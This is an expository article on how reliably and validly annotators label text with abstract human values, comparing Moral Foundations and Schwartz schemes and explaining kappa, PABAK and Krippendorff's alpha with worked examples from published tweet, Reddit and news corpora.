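# Reliability and validity of labeling text with abstract human values

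## What does it mean to label a passage with a value?

Value labeling means marking passages of text with the abstract values they express, such as justice, compassion or autonomy. Social scientists label tweets, speeches and news articles to study moral language. Companies and auditors label datasets and AI output to learn which values these convey. The annotator who assigns the labels may be a trained student, a paid crowd worker or a language model. Each label depends on the text, but also heavily on the question the annotator had to answer and the list of values the annotator could choose from.

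Readers can see different values in the same passage. One argument against American three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders, is that they can put young people away for life "without a chance to straight out their life". One reader will label this justice, because the punishment outruns the crime. Another will label it compassion for the young, and a third autonomy, because the state takes control of a person's whole life. The argument comes from the data for Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, a competition in which research teams built programs to detect 20 categories of value in arguments. The organizers supplied reference labels, which are treated as correct when scoring an annotator or a program. For this argument they are achievement, face (one's public image), caring, tolerance and objectivity. They don't include the category that contains justice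 or either of the two that contain autonomy. Another argument in the same file, that public defenders should be mandatory because some people can't afford a lawyer, is labeled only with the justice category, though many readers would call it compassionate.

### Mentioning, endorsing, holding and perceiving a value

Labeling a passage with a value is difficult partly because "expresses" can mean four things. A passage can mention a value, endorse it, reveal that its author holds it, or leave a reader with the impression of it.

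Searching for value words shows only whether a passage mentions a value. A search of the three-strikes argument would not find "justice", "mercy" or "freedom". A value word can also appear where the value is absent. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) warn their annotators about "fairly", which has a moral meaning in a sentence about treating every person fairly but not in "fairly universal protocol".

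A reader has to follow a passage's argument to tell whether it endorses a value. An editorial that mocks calls for compassion, for example, mentions compassion but argues for something else. Touché labels an argument by whether it "draws on" a value, and defines each category by what such arguments favor, such as giving people a second chance or reducing surveillance.

Which values the author holds is a separate question, and the text often doesn't contain enough to answer it. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a collection of 35,108 labeled tweets, discuss the message "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." If a secular liberal worried about civil rights wrote it, it is probably a complaint about fairness. If a conservative Christian wrote it, it is more likely about purity. Hoover and colleagues therefore train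 annotators to go by explicit signals and to infer intent only where they can strongly defend the inference. Trager and colleagues, an overlapping team, reuse the abortion message but ask annotators to decide whether the author is communicating a moral concern. Their annotators may act on a guess about intent if they also record low confidence. Anyone who pools the two collections should expect this difference to affect the labels.

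Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the reader's impression in *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*. In one post, which included the words "Not all disabilities are visible!", all their annotators saw strong concern for equality and none saw tradition. They split on humility, with some reading the post as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers and others barely seeing that at all. Epstein and colleagues accept both readings as valid. Their term "value expression" is useful for describing what most labeling projects try to measure, which is the degree to which a passage conveys a given value, whether or not its author holds that value.

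### The moral foundations

Most projects take their list of values from one of two psychological theories. The first to be used in text research was Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It is meant to explain why moral judgments vary so much between and within societies yet draw on a small set of recurring concerns. The original version has five concerns, each with a virtue pole (what people should do) and a vice pole (what they should not). The example words below come from Hoover and colleagues' instructions to their annotators.

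| Foundation | Words for the virtue | Words for the vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | compassion, protect | kill, suffer |
| Fairness / cheating | justice, equal, honesty | unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty / betrayal | solidarity, family | betray, abandon |
| Authority / subversion | duty, law, order | chaos, disorder |
| Purity / degradation | sacred, pure | dirty, disgusting |

Many researchers merge the two poles of a value, such as care and harm. Hoover and colleagues label them separately, because a tweet about someone getting hurt may not express care, and "We must end suffering" is not quite the same sentiment as a call for kindness. Their annotators had 11 labels to choose from for each tweet, including "nonmoral."

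*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality. Critics had complained that moral foundations theory left out concern about inequality, and other researchers had found that people's beliefs about distribution come in two separable kinds. Equality covers equal treatment, equal say and equal shares, while proportionality covers rewards and punishments that match effort, merit or guilt. A person can want merit rewarded and also want less inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Surveys in 25 populations supported the split.

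Converting an old "fairness" label to the new scheme therefore requires rereading the text. The three-strikes argument would probably become proportionality, because life in prison exceeds what the young offender deserves. It would become equality only if the reader used knowledge of who receives three-strikes sentences.

### Schwartz's values

Shalom Schwartz's theory is broader, since it includes many values, such as pleasure or success, that are not moral in the ordinary sense. Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. His 1992 theory had 10 values, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range into 19.

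| Original value | Core meaning | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
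| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting people or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle, so universalism at the bottom of the table borders on self-direction at the top. Neighboring values are compatible, and distant ones tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colors and wrote in 1992 that the theory's partitioning of it "is arbitrary". Annotators nevertheless have to choose separate labels. If one annotator labels a passage benevolence and another labels it universalism, they disagree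 about the border between neighboring values, but if the second chooses power, they have read the passage in nearly opposite ways. A simple count of matching labels treats both disagreements the same.

The 19 values have held up fairly well as a description of what people report about themselves. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it reliably measured 15 of the 19 in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, measured all 19 consistently in 9,590 people. Both studies asked people about their own goals, so whether a reader can find the same 19 distinctions in a stranger's sentence has to be tested separately. Projects also alter the list. For example, Touché's 20 categories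 are the refined 19 plus "universalism: objectivity", the unbiased search for truth.

### Justice, compassion and autonomy in the two schemes

Each of the three everyday words has more than one possible counterpart in at least one of the two schemes.

| Word | Moral foundations | Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness; later equality or proportionality | Universalism–concern |
| Compassion | Care | Benevolence–caring or universalism–concern |
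| Autonomy | Fairness, or the proposed liberty foundation | Self-direction–thought or self-direction–action |

Schwartz defines universalism–concern as commitment to "equality, justice, and protection for all people", which fits equal treatment much better than rewarding people according to what they deserve. A demand that hard workers earn more than slackers is a clear case of proportionality, but it has no obvious match among Schwartz's 19 values.

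Whether compassion counts as benevolence or universalism–concern depends on who receives it. Schwartz and colleagues define benevolence as concern for the welfare of one's own group, and universalism–concern as concern for the welfare of everyone in society. Touché lists compassion and second chances under "benevolence: caring", which explains the label on the three-strikes argument. That label is doubtful by Schwartz's criterion. The young offenders are strangers to almost everyone who will read the argument, so universalism–concern fits better.

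Autonomy is the hardest of the three to place. Hoover and colleagues tell annotators that the fairness foundation "generates ideas of justice, rights, and autonomy", so in their collection two of the three words can end up under one label. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, whose work Moral Foundations Theory builds on, named an entire ethic "autonomy", alongside community and divinity. The theory's proponents have also considered a separate liberty foundation, centered on resentment of people who dominate others. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) did preliminary work on this foundation and found that support for lifestyle liberty and economic liberty can differ. A mostly liberal cluster of respondents averaged 3.95 for lifestyle liberty and 2.44 for economic liberty, while a mostly libertarian cluster averaged 4.67 and 4.24. A single label for both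 kinds of liberty would cover both a defense of gay marriage and an attack on business taxes.

One passage can also need several of these labels. Touché's data include an argument that schools should allow a student to pray if it does not disturb classes. Its reference labels are tradition, universalism–concern, and both kinds of self-direction.

### Choices in every labeling task

Even with a fixed list of values, the designers of a labeling task have to decide what text annotators look at. Hoover and colleagues used whole tweets, and Touché used short arguments split into a conclusion, a premise and a stance. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes the data for a later competition, about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Annotators highlighted the shortest span that expressed a value. Small units make it clear which words led to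 a label, but a value may only be apparent from the surrounding text.

Designers must also choose whether to allow one label per passage or several. Hoover and colleagues asked annotators which moral foundation was dominant in a text. The annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a foundation was present but far less on which one dominated, so the researchers now recommend marking each foundation as present or absent. A prayer for a sick friend can then count as both purity and care.

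A label that records only whether a value is present omits how strongly the passage reflects the value and whether it describes the value as attained or constrained. Epstein and colleagues asked raters for the degree to which a post reflects a value. To avoid asking for 19 judgments per post, they started with broad groups of values and showed the specific values only when a rater had marked the broader group as present. A rater who misses a broad group therefore never sees the specific values in it. The annotators of the manifesto sentences recorded whether a value was attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso, following earlier work, merged the two into presence. A sentence about a law that protects forests and one about a law that destroys them can then receive the same label.

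A "none" option is important because about half of the sentences in the manifesto and news data express no value, and without that option annotators would have to invent one. Trager and colleagues added a middle option, "thin morality", for judgments such as "he's a good guy" that express approval or condemnation without pointing to a particular foundation.

Studies also differ in whom they choose as annotators. Hoover and colleagues trained 13 undergraduates, 10 of whom placed themselves on the liberal side. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the best five, judged partly by how well they agreed with the others. Epstein and colleagues instead recruited 1,079 online participants, with nearly equal shares leaning Democratic and Republican, who each rated 30 posts. Annotators in the small trained groups share a vocabulary and perhaps blind spots. Picking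 annotators for their agreement also raises measured agreement, whether or not it makes the labels more accurate.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently different annotators, or the same annotator on separate occasions, label the same passage. Researchers usually report it with statistics such as kappa, which correct for agreement expected by chance. Validity is how well a label measures the value it names.

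Consistent labels can be wrong. Hoover and colleagues give the example "OMG I am going to MURDER THAT DOG, it is just TOO CUTE". If annotators follow a rule to code only the literal content, they will all mark it as harm, and they will do so again if they repeat the task. Their labels will be perfectly reliable but wrong, because the writer is expressing affection for the dog.

Validity also depends on which of the four meanings of "expresses" a study needs. A program that counts loyalty words returns the same count every time, and that count may be a good record of what a text mentions, but it can fail as evidence of the values the author holds. Trager and colleagues point to earlier research that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a morality questionnaire. The use of care, fairness and purity words correlated with the matching concerns, but the use of authority and loyalty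 words did not.

Hoover and colleagues doubt that moral labels can be checked against a standard, as most disputed physical measurements can be checked against a better instrument. They regard consensus within some group as the closest substitute, so they treat low agreement among trained annotators as possible evidence that the link between a passage and a moral foundation is weak or even illusory. They write that training people until they stop disagreeing "does not change this fact but rather hides it".

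## How is agreement between annotators measured?

The simplest measure of reliability is observed agreement, the share of passages to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers calculate the share of label pairs that match on each passage, then average over all passages. But annotators agree fairly often even when they label at random. Two annotators who flip coins to decide whether a passage expresses compassion will agree about half the time. If both ignore the text and say "no" to 95% of passages at random, they will agree on about 90.5%.

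Most published figures therefore correct for chance. The kappa coefficients all have the same form, where A is observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The denominator is the largest improvement over chance that annotators could have made, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement they achieved. Nobody can directly observe the agreement expected by chance, E, so each coefficient requires an assumption about how annotators would label if they weren't responding to the text.

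**Cohen's kappa** is for two annotators and assumes that each uses each label at their own rate. The agreement expected by chance is E = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k), summed over the labels, where p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of passages to which the first and second annotators give label k.

**Fleiss' kappa** works for any number of annotators and assumes that chance labels all come from the same distribution. Expected agreement is E = Σ p(k)², where p(k) is the share of all annotators' labels that are k. Observed agreement on a passage is Σ n(k) × (n(k) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)), where n(k) is the number of the passage's n annotators who chose label k, and A is the average over passages.

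**Krippendorff's alpha** is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average difference between two labels on the same passage and Dₑ is the average difference between two labels drawn from the whole pool. If every mismatch counts as a difference of 1, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing because each passage contributes whatever pairs of labels it has.

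**PABAK** for a yes/no label is 2A − 1. This is the kappa formula with E fixed at one half, so it assumes that chance would produce as many yeses as noes, however rare the label is.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example that shows how much the assumption matters. Two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. Meg says yes to two and Owen to four, and they agree on six of the ten.

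| Coefficient | Assumption about chance | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Meg says yes 20% of the time, Owen 40% | .56 | .09 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Both say yes 30% of the time | .58 | .05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two labels drawn from the 20, without replacement | .56 | .10 |
| PABAK | Both say yes 50% of the time | .50 | .20 |

Researchers have disagreed over whether to calculate chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies or from pooled frequencies. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give a case with 65% agreement in which one annotator uses a label 75 times in 100 and the other uses it 40 times. Cohen's kappa, which keeps the frequencies separate, is .42, and the pooled version is .27. They prefer Cohen's for most labeling of dialogue because annotators' habits differ, but would report both. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement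 for Computational Linguistics*, recommend a pooled coefficient for testing whether other annotators would reproduce the labels. That is usually the aim with value labels. If one annotator sees authority twice as often as another, the results depend on whom the project hired, and the coefficient should reflect that.

All of these figures are also valid only if annotators work independently. Hoover and colleagues settled some early disagreements in their Twitter corpus by discussion and changed labels where necessary. If the changed labels stayed in the data, the published agreement is somewhat too high.

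### Why rare labels pull kappa down

Di Eugenio and Glass compare two pairs of annotators who each agree on 90 of 100 items. In the first pair, both annotators use the two labels equally often, and kappa is .80. In the second, both use one label 95 times and the other 5 times, and kappa is −.05. PABAK is .80 for both pairs.

Di Eugenio and Glass would describe both pairs as being in substantial agreement, and they regard kappa's behavior here as a defect. Artstein and Poesio think the low score is deserved, and for value labels they seem to be right. In the skewed example, each annotator used the rare label five times, but never on the same item as the other, so their labels give no evidence that they can recognize the rare category. Artstein makes the same point elsewhere with an even rarer category. Two annotators who mark completely different 1% portions of a text still agree on 98% of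 it.

Users of rare labels most need to know how often a second annotator confirms a "yes". Positive agreement measures this as 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of passages both annotators mark, and b and c are the numbers marked by only one or only the other. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, calculated it for two veterinarians who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, yet kappa was .18. Agreement was 94% on "fit" but only 22% on "unfit", the verdict the examination is meant to detect. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to .77. Rare labels also make kappa imprecise in small samples. The 95% confidence interval around .18 ran from −.02 to .38.

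### Two cells from the Twitter corpus

Hoover and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa and PABAK for every moral foundation in each of seven collections of tweets. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the base rate and the positive agreement. For example, for purity in the tweets posted during the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, kappa is .23 and PABAK is .95.

1. PABAK = 2A − 1, so A = (1 + .95) / 2 = .975.
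2. Rearranging the kappa formula gives 1 − E = (1 − A) / (1 − κ) = .025 / .77 = .0325.
3. If y is the base rate, pooled chance agreement is E = y² + (1 − y)², so 1 − E = 2y(1 − y). Then y(1 − y) = .0162, and y is about .0165, or 1.7%.
4. Every mismatched pair contains exactly one "yes". The share of yeses that another annotator contradicts is therefore (1 − A) / 2y = .025 / .033, or about 76%. The other 24% are confirmed.

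The same steps for loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets give a very different picture.

| | Purity, Baltimore | Loyalty, Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | .23 | .64 |
| PABAK | .95 | .87 |
| Observed agreement, A | .975 | .935 |
| 1 − E | .0325 | .181 |
| Base rate, y | 1.7% | 10% |
| Positive agreement | 24% | 68% |

Purity has a higher PABAK than loyalty, although a second annotator is almost three times as likely to confirm a loyalty label as a purity label. Steps 2 to 4 combine into the formula positive agreement = κ + (1 − κ)y. When y is small, the last term is close to zero, so kappa for a rare label is roughly the chance that a second annotator confirms it.

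The corpus offers a rough check on the base rates. At least half of the annotators marked loyalty in 523 of the 5,257 Black Lives Matter tweets, or 9.9%, which is very close to the calculated rate. At least half marked purity in 40 of the 5,593 Baltimore tweets, or 0.7%. This should be lower than the calculated 1.7%, because most purity labels there came from an annotator whose choice the others didn't share. Rounding in the published coefficients means the purity base rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 1.8%, but this hardly changes the 24%.

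Hoover and colleagues conclude from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high" across the corpus, but this overstates agreement on the rarer foundations. Annotators who assigned purity labels at random to 1.7% of the Baltimore tweets would reach a PABAK of about .94, compared with .95 for the trained annotators. For authority in the same tweets, PABAK is .85 and kappa is −.01. These two values imply a base rate of about 4% and positive agreement of about 3%, so an annotator was no more likely to label a tweet as authority when another annotator had done so.

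PABAK is still useful alongside kappa because a wide gap between the two is a sign that a label is rare. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using it to help interpret kappa, not to replace it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as judges of AI safety, reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because some of its labels are very skewed.

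### How much agreement is enough?

The best-known thresholds come from content analysis, the field that draws conclusions from systematically labeled texts. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least .8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between .667 and .8. In 1996 Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics, where it became a convention, although according to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original description of the lower boundary was "highly tentative and cautious". By 2004 Krippendorff called even .8 "a pretty low standard".

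Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which .2 to .4 is "fair", .4 to .6 "moderate" and .6 to .8 "substantial". Agreement on loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, at .64, is therefore "substantial" on this scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under the stricter convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives .6 as generally acceptable, and *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes .667 as "moderate agreement" without mentioning that conclusions at that level should be tentative.

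Many researchers doubt that any fixed cutoff suits subjective labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read texts before choosing the one they prefer, found an alpha of .25 and described it as fair and within the usual range for subjective tasks. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, reports a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with benchmarks based on how well results hold up when researchers repeat the labeling.

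With an alpha of .25, one person's label is a poor guide to the next person's, whether the annotators were careless or honestly disagreed. This holds even though readers may really differ about a passage, which is a reason for leniency. How much the low agreement matters depends on how the labels are used. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned well from very noisy labels as long as the disagreements were random, but badly from fairly reliable labels when the disagreements had a pattern. Averaging over several annotators can also support a total or a trend that no single annotator's labels could, but a claim about one particular passage has neither safeguard.

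### Graded ratings

Exact matches are too strict a test when annotators rate how strongly a passage expresses each value. Epstein and colleagues, whose raters scored social media posts on 19 Schwartz values from 0 to 6, mainly used Spearman's rank correlation. For each post, this method ranks each rater's 19 ratings from lowest to highest, then correlates the ranks of two raters. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. Because only the order matters, a rater who never goes above 3 can agree perfectly with one who uses the whole scale.

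The method works badly when most ratings are zero. Suppose two people each give a post eighteen 0s and a single 1, but one sees a trace of humility and the other a trace of caring. They agree that the post expresses almost nothing. In each list the tied zeros share the average rank of 9.5 and the 1 has rank 19. The mean rank is 10, so each zero lies 0.5 below the mean and each 1 lies 9 above it. The correlation is then:

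(17 × 0.25 − 2 × 4.5) / (18 × 0.25 + 81) = −4.75 / 85.5 ≈ −.06

If both people had noticed the same trace, the correlation would have been 1. If both give only zeros, the correlation is undefined, so Epstein and colleagues have to drop the post even though the agreement is perfect. They call the measure extremely conservative and use it to compare people with models, not as an absolute level of agreement.

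They also report mean absolute error, the average distance between two sets of ratings in points on the scale. For the humility and caring example it is 2/19, or about 0.11 points out of 6, which matches the intuition that the ratings are nearly identical. Like PABAK, it can make an annotator who misses a rare value look accurate. If a value is rated 3 in one post out of 20 and 0 in the rest, an annotator who always answers 0 has an error of only 0.15 despite missing every expression of the value.

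### Distances between values

Krippendorff's alpha can handle graded ratings too, because researchers can choose how much each disagreement counts. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5. Alpha is .743 if all mismatches count equally, .815 if the numbers are treated as ranks, and .849 if they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale. This choice determines whether the labels meet the .8 threshold, so researchers should make it before they see the results.

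For categories arranged in a circle, Krippendorff gives the squared difference as sin²(180° × d/U), where d is the number of steps between two categories and U is the number of steps around the circle. With Schwartz's ten original values spaced evenly, a disagreement between the neighbors benevolence and universalism would count as about .10, and one between benevolence and power, four steps apart, as about .90. The weights also shrink the expected disagreement, so alpha goes up only if annotators confuse neighbors more often than chance would predict. Even spacing is a convenience, since Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values but not the exact distances between them.

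### Highlighted spans

Some projects ask annotators to highlight the words that express a value, so there is no fixed list of items on which to compare their labels. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) had two trained coders highlight moral language in German political manifestos. Exact matches made up 45–48% of a coder's spans, but 75–80% shared at least one word with a span the other coder had marked. Each result is a range because the coders marked different numbers of spans, so the percentage depends on whose spans are used as the total.

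Many of the mismatches were over where a span began or ended, such as whether to include a modifier, so the exact-match figure understates how well the coders agreed on where the moral language was. The one-word rule can overstate agreement, since a coder who highlighted whole paragraphs would overlap with nearly everything. Neither figure corrects for chance. Where the spans overlapped, the coders chose the same type of label, such as a moral value or an immoral act, in 724 of 868 cases (83%). Rehbein and colleagues conclude that the standard agreement measures don't suit moral language, because annotators often can't tie it to particular words.

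## How well do people agree on moral foundations?

Annotators agree on moral foundations more often than they would by chance, but their agreement is usually below an alpha of .667, the minimum that content analysts usually require for even tentative conclusions. Published agreement scores range from below zero to 1.00. Much of this variation seems to come from the kind of text, the question annotators had to answer, and how much they could talk to each other.

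### The Twitter corpus

Hoover and colleagues had at least three trained undergraduates label each of 35,108 tweets, which covered seven topics. The table gives Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) for each virtue and vice, and the last column is the unweighted average across the seven topics.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Baltimore protests | Black Lives Matter | 2016 election | Hate speech | #MeToo | Hurricane Sandy | Average |
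|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .25 | .33 | .42 | .32 | .10 | .28 | .44 | .31 |
| Harm | .20 | .18 | .39 | .30 | .37 | .35 | .46 | .32 |
| Fairness | .31 | .17 | .53 | .44 | .03 | .33 | .33 | .31 |
| Cheating | .25 | .27 | .49 | .41 | .16 | .36 | .42 | .34 |
| Loyalty | .23 | .32 | .64 | .22 | .11 | .33 | .20 | .29 |
| Betrayal | .06 | .24 | .36 | .17 | .13 | .18 | .18 | .19 |
| Authority | .31 | −.01 | .54 | .18 | −.10 | .19 | .29 | .20 |
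| Subversion | .19 | .05 | .53 | .23 | .08 | .17 | .24 | .21 |
| Purity | .20 | .23 | .28 | .19 | .10 | .28 | .16 | .21 |
| Degradation | .19 | .11 | .27 | .22 | .07 | .28 | .19 | .19 |

None of the 70 kappas reaches .667, and the four above .5 are all from the Black Lives Matter tweets. Kappa varied more by topic than by label. Averaged over the ten labels, it is about .45 for Black Lives Matter and .11 for hate speech, while the averages for single labels range only from .19 to .34. But the topics also had different annotators. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) mapped who had labeled which tweets and found groups of annotators with no tweets in common. Agreement may have been higher for Black Lives Matter because the tweets were easier to label or because the people who labeled them were more alike.

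A single annotator can also lower kappa. For authority in the hate speech tweets, kappa is −.10 and PABAK, which adjusts for rare labels, is .57. These figures imply that annotators marked authority about 11% of the time, but only 29 of nearly 5,000 tweets got the label from at least half of their annotators. Almost the same figures would result if one of three annotators marked authority on a third of the tweets and the other two almost never did. That would look more like a misunderstanding about the label than three people struggling with hard cases.

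Hoover and colleagues' table has an error: the columns for Hurricane Sandy and for all tweets together are identical. The figures almost certainly belong to Sandy. They imply that annotators marked care in about 21% of tweets and harm in about 20%. This is consistent with *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017), in which three annotators labeled 4,191 Sandy tweets and a majority saw care or harm in 43% of them. Across the whole corpus, by contrast, Ren and colleagues' counts put care and harm together at only 20% of annotations. Ren and colleagues' recalculation with Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide to agreement across the corpus. They describe agreement as low to moderate, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

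The two papers also give different numbers of annotators: Hoover and colleagues report 13, and Ren and colleagues report 23. The larger number is more likely to be right for the released data, because Ren and colleagues worked with the individual labels and fit separate parameters for each annotator. Perhaps only 13 annotators filled in the questionnaires about their politics and moral values. If so, the mostly liberal profile that Hoover and colleagues report describes little more than half of the annotators.

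### How the tweets were chosen

Moral language was too rare for random sampling, even on these topics. Hoover and colleagues therefore used a program that places words with related meanings close together, and scored each tweet by its closeness to a few seed words for each virtue and vice. For each topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten labels, plus 500 with scores near zero. Before removing duplicates, they had thus chosen about 91% of the tweets for their closeness to moral words.

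This selection probably makes agreement higher than it would be on ordinary tweets. It makes the labels more common, which tends to raise kappa, and it favors tweets with explicit moral content. An auditor who labels a random sample of posts should expect more borderline cases and rarer labels.

Hoover and colleagues told annotators to aim for consistency, but to avoid rules of thumb that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment. Some early disagreements were settled by discussion, but otherwise their kappas are closer to how trained readers really differ than those from a team that practiced until it agreed.

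### Splitting fairness in the Reddit corpus

Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus contains 16,123 comments about American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes PABAK in both this corpus and the Twitter corpus as middling. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Trager and colleagues kept five of their 27 trainees partly for how well they agreed, and because they split fairness into equality and proportionality.

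Splitting a label tends to lower agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark fairness in 100 comments, and 60 of those comments are the same. Positive agreement, the share of marks that the other annotator confirms, is 60%. If they then have to choose between equality and proportionality, and they choose the same label in 45 of the 60 shared comments, positive agreement over the two new labels is 45%. They still agree that fairness is at stake in the other 15 comments, but this no longer counts. As long as each annotator picks only one of the two labels, the split cannot raise this percentage unless the new definitions also make people better at noticing fairness. A low figure for proportionality is therefore not evidence that the Reddit annotators were worse than the Twitter annotators at recognizing fairness.

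Nguyen and colleagues merged the two labels back into fairness when they pooled the corpora to train a classifier. They also counted a foundation as present if even one annotator marked it, because they think people are more likely to miss moral content than to see it where there is none. That may be true, but it means that only one annotator marked most of the positive examples for a label like purity.

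### Six studies of news articles

Older content analyses reported much better agreement than the Twitter corpus. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) gives the earlier range as .73 to 1.00, but its own list of studies includes a few lower results: .67 for purity in newspaper headlines, .68 for a set of film plots, and 0 for authority and purity in children's television, where at least one annotator had marked the value absent throughout. Most of the listed results are above .7, and Weber and colleagues wanted to know whether independent annotators could match them.

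In their first four studies, students labeled political news from *The New York Times*, Reuters, CBS News and *The Washington Post*. The researchers chose articles containing words from a moral dictionary so that there would be moral content to label. Each student chose the article's most important moral foundation from a list of six, including liberty, and then the second most important. Students also selected up to four people or organizations in the article and chose a foundation for each.

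The students' training differed greatly. Two groups, totaling 19 students, took year-long honors seminars on the theory and trained for the task about two and a half hours a week. Three research assistants had an hour of online training and then weekly meetings. A group of 225 students had only the hour of online training. Weber and colleagues calculated agreement for every pair of annotators and averaged the results.

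| Group | Kappa, main foundation | Kappa, people and organizations | Alpha, main foundation | Alpha, match on main or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors seminars | .20 | .21 | .14 | .18 |
| Research assistants | .15 | .14 | .10 | .14 |
| Online training only | .13 | .09 | .11 | .17 |

Weber and colleagues conclude that training made no substantial difference. This is a little too strong, since kappa for people and organizations was more than twice as high in the seminar groups as in the group with an hour's training. But that difference may not be due to training alone, because students were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the seminar students had a stake in the results, which they were going to present at a conference. Even after a year of training, agreement was still far below .667.

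Weber and colleagues report the full results for one pair of seminar students, who chose the same main foundation for 53 of 126 articles. Positive agreement works out to 56% for care, 52% for fairness, 37% for loyalty, 23% for authority, 9% for liberty and 0% for purity. One student chose liberty for 17 articles, and the other labeled nine of those fairness.

Having to decide which foundation mattered most may have lowered agreement among the students, but it can't be the only cause. When Weber and colleagues counted a pair as agreeing if either of their two choices matched, alpha in the seminar groups only rose from .14 to .18.

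### Which pairs agreed more?

Weber and colleagues then used 23 characteristics of the articles and annotators to predict agreement in almost 9,900 pairs. The best predictor was the variety of words in an article, and pairs agreed less when the variety was greater (a standardized coefficient of −.27). They agreed more when they were confident in their labels (.13) and when they had similar views of how society should work (.12). Similarity in gender, party politics and personal concern for fairness had coefficients of only .03 or .04.

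All 23 characteristics together explained 5.6% of the variance in agreement. Weber and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is partly signal and not just noise, but the signal is small. The statistical tests also overstate the significance of the results, because the same annotator appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

On the other hand, 5.6% may understate how much people's views matter. The students with only online training labeled about eight articles each, so many pairs had few articles in common. Kappas for single pairs in this group ranged from −1 to 1. Some of that variation comes from having so few articles to compare, and no characteristic of the annotators could predict that part.

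### Highlighting instead of choosing

Weber and colleagues simplified the task in their last two studies by assigning each annotator a foundation instead of asking them to choose one. The annotator then highlighted any text in an article that seemed related to that foundation. In the fifth study, 227 students highlighted 20 articles. In the sixth, 557 people recruited online highlighted 1,010 articles from a politically wider range of outlets.

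Measuring agreement took several steps:

1. A program turned each highlight into a list of word stems, giving less weight to common words.
2. It calculated how similar each highlight was to every other highlight in the same article.
3. It averaged these similarities separately for each assigned foundation. A care highlight, for example, got one average for its similarity to care highlights, another for fairness highlights, and so on.
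4. It counted a match if the highest average was for the highlight's own foundation.

With five foundations, guessing would match about 20% of the time. The students matched in 23–35% of cases, depending on the foundation and on whether they worked with one foundation throughout or a new one for each article. The online participants matched in 22–31%. Weber and colleagues also simulated annotators who highlighted random stretches of text of realistic length. The human annotators did better than the simulated ones on every foundation, so people looking for care, for example, do mark somewhat different words from people looking for authority.

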